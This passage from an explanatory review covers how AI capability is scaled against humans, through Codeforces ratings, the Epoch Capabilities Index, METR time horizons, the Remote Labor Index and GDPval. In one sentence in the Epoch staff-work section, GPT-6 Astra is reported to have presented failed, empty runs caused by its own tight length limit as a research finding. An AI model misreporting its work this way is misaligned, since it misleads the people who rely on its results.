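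Comparing a system directly with human contestants avoids that difficulty. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a system that outscored the best human contestant on the problems of the 2026 school olympiad under the same time and submission limits. Scores on LiveCodeBench, an older benchmark that reports a plain percentage, are also close to the maximum. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5 percent, and the company has stopped testing new models on it.

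*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is that year's main critique of the other method, which places a model in a contest's standings. It tested five models on recent Codeforces contests, changing one condition at a time. The order of submissions matters because each failed submission before a success lowers the score. If a model has three right answers and six wrong ones, an evaluator can submit a right one first or all the wrong ones first. Changing the order moved one model's rating by 394 points in one contest. The typical effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three answers and 70 with nine.

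A model's rating can change substantially when the test is repeated. Over the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2 averaged a rating of 1832 in one run and 1503 in the next, while Kimi K2 stayed within 30 points over three runs. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points.

Their largest effect, a difference of 1,122 points between divisions, is less convincing. It is based on two contests per division, and its direction is the opposite of LiveCodeBench Pro's, with the lowest ratings in the easiest division. Two models also got exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, which looks more like an artifact of the calculation than a measurement of either model.

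Published ratings of the same model can differ widely. According to Zheng, Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's developers first reported a rating of 2029 and later gave 1530 for the same version. Its rating was 1442 on LiveCodeBench Pro and is 1161 in Codesota's copy. The highest rating would put it in about the top 2 percent of contestants, and the lowest outside the top 30 percent.

Evaluators still use different rules. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows up to eight submissions per problem over 40 contests, adjusts the score for expected penalties, and reports results with and without a Python tool. *Solvita* (2026) describes its number as an estimate for particular contests rather than an official Codeforces rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend fixing the contests and the order of submissions, and running every model several times. Testing models under one such protocol would at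 least rank them fairly against each other, but how closely their ratings matched the human scale would still depend on the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed.

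## Putting human groups on a scale built from many benchmarks

Codeforces can rate its problems because thousands of people try to solve them. On most AI benchmarks, only a handful of people have tried the problems, and often nobody has. Developers also test different AI models on different benchmarks. To put all the benchmarks on one scale, researchers have to start with the AI models' scores and add people afterwards.

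Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the scale from the AI side. They gave each AI model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. This is the Rasch formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question, with a separate slope for each benchmark. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A mixture of easy and very hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

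Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 50 percent on it, so X's capability is 0. X scores 27 percent on the other benchmark, which must have a difficulty of 1. Model Y has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73 percent, which puts Y's capability at 2. The formula predicts that Y would score 88 percent on the easier benchmark, which it never took.

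Linking the benchmarks requires enough overlap in the models tested on them, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values that works like a weak prior. The fit takes a few seconds.

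Like a chess rating list, this scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a set of common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

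That rate is fairly stable. When the researchers refitted the scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median was 0.54 units a year. The shape of the curve is less certain. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve. The two curves differ little in the middle but a lot near 100 percent, where many of the human scores are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

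Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same equation but fits it differently, by estimating a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average for each capability with a 90 percent interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

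WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in the index, but their slopes differ. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal strength better, but over a narrower range.

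According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0. Where it knows how many of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also counts the best achievable score as 100 percent. The correction for faulty questions can be large, since Epoch AI put the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43 percent for the three lower tiers.

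Each refit uses all the data, so a model's index value can change even if nobody has tested it again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put it at 169 and reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. That criticism is right about what the points mean, because the intervals come from the assumptions of the fit, and it applies equally to the distance between two groups of people on such a scale. The index is still good for ranking AI models and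 for noticing when progress speeds up or slows down.

The overall score is also an average over different skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 on software engineering and 164 overall. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in 2025. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

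A single number can summarize an AI model's results on many benchmarks because the scores rise together. *Epoch AI's 9 big questions benchmarks can help answer (2026)* offers two explanations. AI models may have some underlying general ability, as IQ researchers propose for people. Or companies may work on every kind of task before each release, which would raise the scores together even without a general ability. The second explanation would be a problem for adding people to the scale, because people are not trained that way.

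### Human tiers as test-takers

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human groups to Ho and colleagues' data. The lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks, sorted them into tiers, and entered each tier as if it were another AI model. The same equation then estimates each tier's capability.

The lab defined four tiers. Average humans are mostly paid crowd workers, skilled generalists are educated people working outside their field, domain experts are specialists with or near a doctorate, and top performers are the best individuals on record. Committees, which combine several people's answers, have separate entries.

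| Human tier | Capability | Scores behind it | When the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | |
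| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

(MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5 has hard competition problems. OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer software. ScienceQA and GSM8K are school-level science and arithmetic, TriviaQA is general knowledge, and PRBench Finance has professional finance tasks. The lab also names TriviaQA among the benchmarks it removed, so the lowest tier may rest on two scores.)

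The dates all come from one straight line through the best three AI models at each point in time. Dividing the distance between tiers by the time between crossings gives about 0.82 units a year for every step. Ho and colleagues' rate was 0.55, but the lab had removed eight benchmarks and changed the anchor to ScienceQA, which can change the size of a unit. At 0.55 of the lab's own units a year, AI models would reach the top tier at the end of 2028, more than three and a half years after the May 2025 crossing.

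Several entries in the table aren't quite what their tier suggests. The 79.6 percent for PRBench Finance is how often human experts agreed with each other, not a score that a committee earned on the test. The FrontierMath figure counts every problem that at least one of several teams, totaling 40 people, solved within four and a half hours. The generalists' 21.9 percent on GPQA Diamond is below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. The experts' 89.8 percent on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators.

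Corrections to a benchmark must also apply to its human scores. If the problems the FrontierMath teams saw were faulty as often as those in the benchmark's lower tiers overall, Epoch AI's rescaling would raise their combined score from 35 to 61 percent. Comparing rescaled AI scores with the original 35 percent would then place the committee far too low.

The lab acknowledges that most tiers have two to four scores and that the underlying studies differ in size, pay, time limits and the tools people could use. It cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who argued at the machine-learning conference ICML that the human baselines in AI evaluations are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and machines. They also proposed a checklist for better baselines.

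A reader of the lab's article objected that models can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts in any ordinary sense, since all three are still employable. The lab answered that real experts took these tests, under time limits, and did worse than the leading models. Both statements are true, because the tiers describe accuracy on closed-ended test questions. A reader who sees "domain expert" in a chart may easily take it to mean more.

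### Two scores of 90 percent

The October 2027 forecast depends on how far the top tier is above the domain experts, which in turn depends on two scores. The best human player scored 90 percent on GeoBench, and a single mathematician, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 90 percent on the MATH benchmark.

Solving the equation for capability shows why that is fragile. For a test-taker with score *s*,

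C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Human baselines show the same ceiling effect as chess results against club players. With a slope of 1, raising a group's score from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04 units to its estimated ability, while an increase from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70. A steeper slope shrinks both additions proportionally.

The table below shows what would happen if the top tier's true score were not 90 percent. It treats the tier's position as if one benchmark decided it, and the dates assume that AI models keep gaining 0.82 units a year.

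| True human score | Change in capability, slope 1 | Change in crossing date, slope 1 | Change in crossing date, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.81 | 12 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| 85% | −0.46 | 7 months earlier | 2 months earlier |
| 95% | +0.75 | 11 months later | 4 months later |
| 98% | +1.69 | 25 months later | 8 months later |
| 99% | +2.40 | 35 months later | 12 months later |

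The lab's 95 percent interval for the crossing runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The lab notes that this leaves out uncertainty about the tier itself. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of five percentage points in the human score could move the date outside that interval.

Errors of this size are easy to make. If someone answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval for their long-run score runs from about 70 to 97 percent. That range corresponds to more than three years of AI progress with a slope of 1, and about thirteen months with a slope of 3. Faulty questions also cause errors. If a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, someone who scores 90 percent may have answered every question correctly, in which case their score sets no upper limit on their ability.

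The choice of curve also affects where human groups fall on the scale. Ho and colleagues' straight line fitted the AI data as well as the S-curve did. If both are equally steep in the middle, the step from 90 to 95 percent is nearly four times as long on the S-curve. We can't tell from the AI scores which distance is right for a human champion.

GeoBench is an odd basis for the top tier. The lab says its main analysis covers primarily technical and scientific tasks, and recognising a country from a photograph is neither. Ho and colleagues' scale also predicts GeoBench scores badly. The medallist's score is more relevant, but it comes from one person on one test. Neither score is much evidence of how the best scientists or engineers would perform.

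### Tests that people find easy

For its main analysis, the lab removed eight benchmarks that were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They include ARC-AGI, SimpleBench (everyday reasoning questions) and HellaSwag (predicting how an ordinary situation continues). When the lab put them back, the average human rose above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

The equation produces this result because benchmark difficulties come almost entirely from AI scores. A test that AI models fail gets a high difficulty, even if people find it trivial. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench. If such a test had a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 1, that score would put them at about 4.1, far above the domain experts at 2.54. The experts could not get a similar boost because researchers had mostly tested them on hard science questions.

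Missing scores explain part of the anomaly. The lab filled some in by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100 percent wherever average people scored above 90 percent. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still placed implausibly high. The lab suspects that adding average people's scores on hard tests would correct the rest.

More data can't fully fix the problem, because on a single axis with positive slopes, a test-taker with a higher predicted score than another on one benchmark has a higher predicted score on all of them. An ordinary adult beats many AI models on visual puzzles but loses to the same models on graduate chemistry, and no position on one axis reproduces both results. Removing the puzzles gives a sensible order of human tiers, but it also removes the evidence that people outperform these models on some tasks.

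### Four axes

In September 2026 the lab replaced its single axis with four. Each test-taker, human or AI, now has four abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄. Each benchmark has four positive weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much it draws on each ability, as well as a difficulty *d* and a guessing floor *g*. The expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The weights let a strong ability make up for a weak one. On a four-option test with a weight of 1 on each of two abilities, a difficulty of 2 and a floor of 25 percent, someone with abilities of 2 and 0 should score 62.5 percent, the same as someone with 1 and 1. A test that draws only on the first ability would give them different scores. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the fit didn't converge.

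Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and the lab had less data relative to what it needed. Only 6 percent of possible test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced two different sets of axes that explained the scores about equally well.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. It doesn't specify how far apart the tiers are, and it leaves out pairs with no obvious order, such as a top performer and a committee of experts. Under the second, each new release in a family of AI models is expected to be better than the one before it, by more if the gap between releases is longer, though the data can outweigh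 this expectation.

With the human ordering alone, the runs still split between two sets of axes, and the fit predicted left-out scores no better than before. With both assumptions, every run found the same axes and predictions improved. The four-axis fit also predicted left-out scores much better than a single-axis fit, so the extra axes describe something real in the data. It is less clear whether four is the right number, and the runs split again with three axes.

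The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table gives the results from six of the ten final runs, with the dates the lab forecast at the time.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models, September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Around skilled generalists, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
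| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (biology and chemistry) | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | Around skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Below people, but untested | None |

The last axis doesn't measure current AI models. Nobody has run a current frontier model on its eight purest benchmarks, which last had new scores in mid-2024, when many models were already close to 90 percent. The lab left this axis out of its forecasts.

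The other four runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human tiers differently. On the agentic axis, the tiers were 2.71 units lower on average, so AI models would soon pass all of them. On fluid intelligence, they were 0.71 units higher, which left the best AI models still below the average human. The forecast dates differ between the two solutions by a few months to several years.

Human data are scarcest where the two solutions disagree most. None of the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis has a human score in the lab's table. The committee of domain experts has scores only on FrontierMath and two PRBench tests, finance and law, and the PRBench figures are again rates of agreement between experts. The forecast that AI models will pass the committee on long practical tasks by mid-2027 therefore depends heavily on the ordering assumption and on other kinds of tests.

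#### How the March forecast held up

Several estimates have replaced the single date of October 2027. On scientific tests, the lab now gives an 85 to 95 percent probability that AI models have already passed every human tier. On fluid intelligence, the top human performers will stay ahead of AI models until mid-2028 if the trend holds.

Progress in AI explains only part of the change between the March and September fits on scientific tests, the axis closest to the March selection of benchmarks. In the March fit, the trend reached the level of domain experts in May 2025. In the September fit, every model since 2023 is above the human baselines. The September fit also changed the estimates for people, partly because it includes human scores that make experts look weaker. Specialists with doctorates averaged 43 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions, against 81 percent for the best AI model,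 and 61 percent on its biology questions, against 88 percent. The lab interprets this axis as rewarding broad recall across a field more than the ability to do science.

The top tier also changed. The Olympiad medallist now counts as a domain expert, and the top performers are the best player on GeoBench and the best human rater on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning problems, who scored 94.4 percent. The tier includes no elite scientist, and its place on the scientific axis comes from those two scores and a rule that top performers must be at least as good as the best high-school competitors. Direct scores, including 95 percent for models against 81 for specialists on GPQA Diamond, give good support to the claim that AI models have passed typical specialists on such exams, but the claim that they have passed the best specialists is much closer to an assumption.

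### Working time as a scale

METR, the AI evaluation organisation, measures task difficulty in human working time instead of estimating it from AI scores. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing, regardless of how long the model takes.

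METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which fits a logistic curve for each AI model. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the Rosetta Stone equation, with the logarithm of *h* as the capability, the logarithm of *t* as the difficulty and *β* as the slope. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks. Here, though, people set the difficulties before any AI model takes the test. The scale also has a familiar unit, time.

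The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR has had to add longer tasks since then, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

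Models do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore describes long tasks whose results can be checked, which are only part of a researcher's daily work.

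#### How much the human times matter

Human baselines can be wrong here as well, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. METR's original analysis averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. Counting failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

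The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or little more than four months of progress at the current pace. An error of a few percentage points in a top performer's benchmark score can shift the estimate by three times as much. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that the available data can't test. If METR's testers on the harder tasks were more skilled, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the doubling time could be wrong.

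Time horizons have some independent support from the benchmark scales. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the horizon fairly well from their capability scores, which explained 85 percent of its variation. They also found that the pace of AI progress nearly doubled around April 2024, close to when METR's doubling time seems to have fallen from seven months to four. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that both accelerations could come from the same measurement flaw, since people build new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. The two scales are also less independent now that METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the Epoch index.

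METR's scale has no tier for the best in the world, because its reference group is people with relevant expertise. Speed is only part of what separates the best experts from good ones, but one could use it to place them on the scale. If the best engineers finished every task in a third of the usual time, the same AI model would have a horizon of 9 hours against them, compared with 27 against ordinary experts. The gap would be 1.6 doublings, or less than six months. This adjustment would not account for problems that most experts can't solve however long they work, which have no natural place on a scale measured in working time.

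Extending the scale upwards is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two people per task would need more than 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding task design. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 32 in about four weeks.

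## Comparing AI with professionals on real work

Architects, video editors and lawyers have no rating list, and two members of the same profession rarely do the same job for the same client. To compare an AI with them, researchers have returned to Thurstone's approach of showing a judge two things and asking which is better. They take a job that a professional has completed and give an AI the same instructions and files. Judges then compare the two results, ideally without knowing which is which, and each verdict counts as a game between the AI and the professional.

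The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the verdicts into a rating gap between the AI and the professional. The same fit can include comparisons between two AI systems, with the professional's rating as the fixed reference point.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from work that people had already been paid to do. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that need physical labour, take a long time to show results, or produce work that judges can't inspect in a web browser. That left 43 categories. They advertised in each one, recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 finished projects, paying $41 each on average. After several rounds of review, and with some projects from other sources, the index has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product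 design, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The comparison isn't blind, because the evaluators use the freelancer's version as their reference.

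Almost every AI deliverable failed in 2025, so the automation rate differed little between systems. Evaluators therefore also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both were acceptable. A three-way split among the evaluators counted as a tie. Mazeika and colleagues turned these results into Elo ratings and fixed the human baseline at 1000.

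The last column of the table shows the rating calculated from the automation rate alone, counting each accepted project as a win over the professional.

| System | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate | Published rating | Rating from automation rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 | 170 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 | 241 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 | 292 |
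| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 | 331 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 | 331 |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 | 364 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 15 | 6.3% | | 530 |
| Opus 4.8 (2026) | 20 | 8.3% | | 583 |
| Fable 5 (2026) | 38 | 15.8% | | 710 |

The AI systems' published ratings are higher than their automation rates imply. Manus is rated 491 points below the human baseline, which predicts an expected score of 5.6 percent, or about 13 projects, but it passed only 6. The other systems also passed fewer projects than their ratings predict. One possible reason is that the two kinds of comparison measure different things. One failed floor plan can be much closer to acceptable than another, but that difference doesn't show how often a client would accept either system's work. The published ratings are useful for ranking the AI systems, while the automation rate is the better guide to how far they are from the freelancers.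 The automation rate is still a rough guide for the 2025 systems, since six successes in 240 projects give a standard error of about 72 rating points.

The 2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the index's developers published in July. (Two newsletters, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* and Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.) Some of the gain since 2025 is due to a better setup for running the models. Each model ran inside the coding tool its developer sells, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. A second AI criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

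The July update also tested whether METR's working-time scale carries over to freelance work and found that it does not. The models' success rate was flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. People's working time is therefore a poor measure of how difficult these projects are for an AI.

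### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers office work more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task might be to make a spreadsheet or slide deck from reference files. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the professionals who helped design the tasks had at least four years of experience in their field and 14 on average. Professionals also graded the deliverables, without knowing which came from the AI.

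Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the rate for the 2024 generation. The experts still won most of the comparisons.

A win-or-tie rate of 50 percent also falls short of parity, because it counts every tie in the AI's favour. Two equally good professionals who tied 30 percent of the time would each win 35 percent, giving each a win-or-tie rate of 65 percent. Suppose an AI wins 36 comparisons in 100, ties 12 and loses 52. Its win-or-tie rate of 48 percent converts to a deficit of 14 rating points. Counting each tie as half a win gives an expected score of 42 percent and a deficit of 56 points.

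Newer models have moved well beyond the 2025 results. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, lists scores for 2026 models on GDPval's public tasks and on its own extended version. These scores aren't win-or-tie rates, so they don't convert into a lead over professionals, but they show a ceiling effect on the public tasks. Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 all score between 84.5 and 86.0 percent on those tasks, and Fable 5 comes last with 78.6 percent. On the extended version, Fable 5 leads with 65.3 percent, and the other four score between 57.8 and 62.9 percent.

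In 2025, the best AI was almost level with professionals on GDPval but more than 600 rating points behind them on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes GDPval as mostly research and writing tasks that include everything the AI needs. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual work, such as product art and video editing.

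### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation in November. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October run in which slightly older models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

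A score of 65 percent still counts as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 percent of the way to acceptable work, because the requirements differ in difficulty and the models may have met the easy ones. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on answer length that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

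Epoch AI checks the AI's work against a fixed list instead of using paired comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues tried lists of requirements for the Remote Labor Index but gave them up because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Epoch AI can partly avoid that problem because its staff know what they want from each task. However, its test has only 11 tasks and reflects the standard of one small research organisation.

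The set of tasks also changes as the models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that the models have mastered keeps the average low, so the score could stay flat for several years even if a lot of work had been automated.

### The distance from a typical professional to the best

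Comparing AI with one professional, or one pool of professionals, fixes a single point on the expertise ladder. It doesn't measure how far apart the people on the ladder are.

Suppose professionals' ratings in a field follow a bell curve, and judges compare an AI with the median professional. If the AI wins half the comparisons, it ranks in the middle of the profession, however widely professionals' ratings vary. But its distance from the best professional depends on how widely they vary, and so does its rank if it wins more or less than half.

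| | Standard deviation of 50 points | 150 points | 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of an AI that wins 50% against the median | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| Percentile of an AI that wins 70% against the median | 99.8th | 84th | 69th |
| Lead of the best of 1,000 professionals over the median | 160 | 480 | 960 |
| Expected score against that person for an AI at the median | 28% | 6% | 0.4% |

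An AI with a 70 percent win rate would be better than almost everyone in the first field, but three in ten professionals in the third would still be better than it. An AI at the median would win more than a quarter of the points against the best person in the first field, but almost none against the best person in the third.

The real studies are harder to interpret than this example because their human work comes from many people of unknown rank. If the AI meets a professional chosen at random each time, the same 70 percent win rate implies a larger lead over the median, because variation in opponents' skill pulls the average win rate toward 50 percent. If professionals' ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points, the lead rises from 147 points to about 215, and the AI's rank rises from the 69th percentile to roughly the 76th. The professionals in these studies are probably also better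 than typical. GDPval's experts are experienced, and freelancers who sell samples of their past work are unlikely to choose their worst samples.

Each Remote Labor Index project has only one human deliverable, so we can't tell from the index how often a second competent freelancer would match the first. If that happened on only 70 percent of projects, an AI with an automation rate of 70 percent would already be as good as a typical freelancer, and 100 percent would be the wrong target. Cost is one reason to collect only one deliverable per project. Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought existing work at a small fraction of its original price, whereas hiring another professional to do all 240 projects would cost about $144,000 at the prices the original freelancers reported.

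Placing an AI among professionals requires knowing how much their skill varies, not just their average score. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists and couldn't use search engines or ask colleagues. With each case treated as an opponent, the AI was about 480 to 550 points above the average physician. Practically no generalist could match it if the standard deviation among physicians is 100 points, but between one in 20 and one in 30 could if it is 300. Specialists with their usual resources might do much better than the generalists tested.

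Law offers a better measurement because so many people take the bar exam that a candidate's rank can be read directly from the scores. Martínez could therefore rank GPT-4 among those who passed without assuming anything about how the scores were spread. His comparison covers only new lawyers, and no exam ranks leading advocates or judges against each other.

The human reference point can also fall above or below AI depending on test conditions, such as the time limit. On a set of AI research tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite from 2025, the best AI systems scored roughly four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

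### When judges disagree

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4 percent of decisions about whether to accept an AI's work. Agreement would be high even by chance, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two judges who each accepted 3 percent of deliverables at random would agree 94 percent of the time. The comparisons between pairs of AI deliverables are more informative. Evaluators chose among three options and agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and they named opposite winners in only 5.9 percent of cases.

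Random mistakes by judges make rating gaps look smaller than they are. An AI rated 400 points below a professional should win one comparison in eleven. If a judge picks the wrong winner 10 percent of the time, the AI will win about 17 percent of comparisons and appear to be only 272 points behind. If three such judges decide by majority vote and their mistakes are independent, the apparent gap rises to about 357 points.

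When an AI's success rate is close to zero, wrongly accepted work distorts its rating the most. If an AI truly succeeds on 2 percent of projects and the judges also pass 2 percent of its failures, its measured success rate nearly doubles, which adds about 120 rating points. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues checked every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

The Center for AI Safety has tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models, whose projects people had passed 3.3 percent of the time on average, and then used it to assess newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25 percent and 8.33 percent. Its ratings for the two models were about 205 and 163 points too high, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

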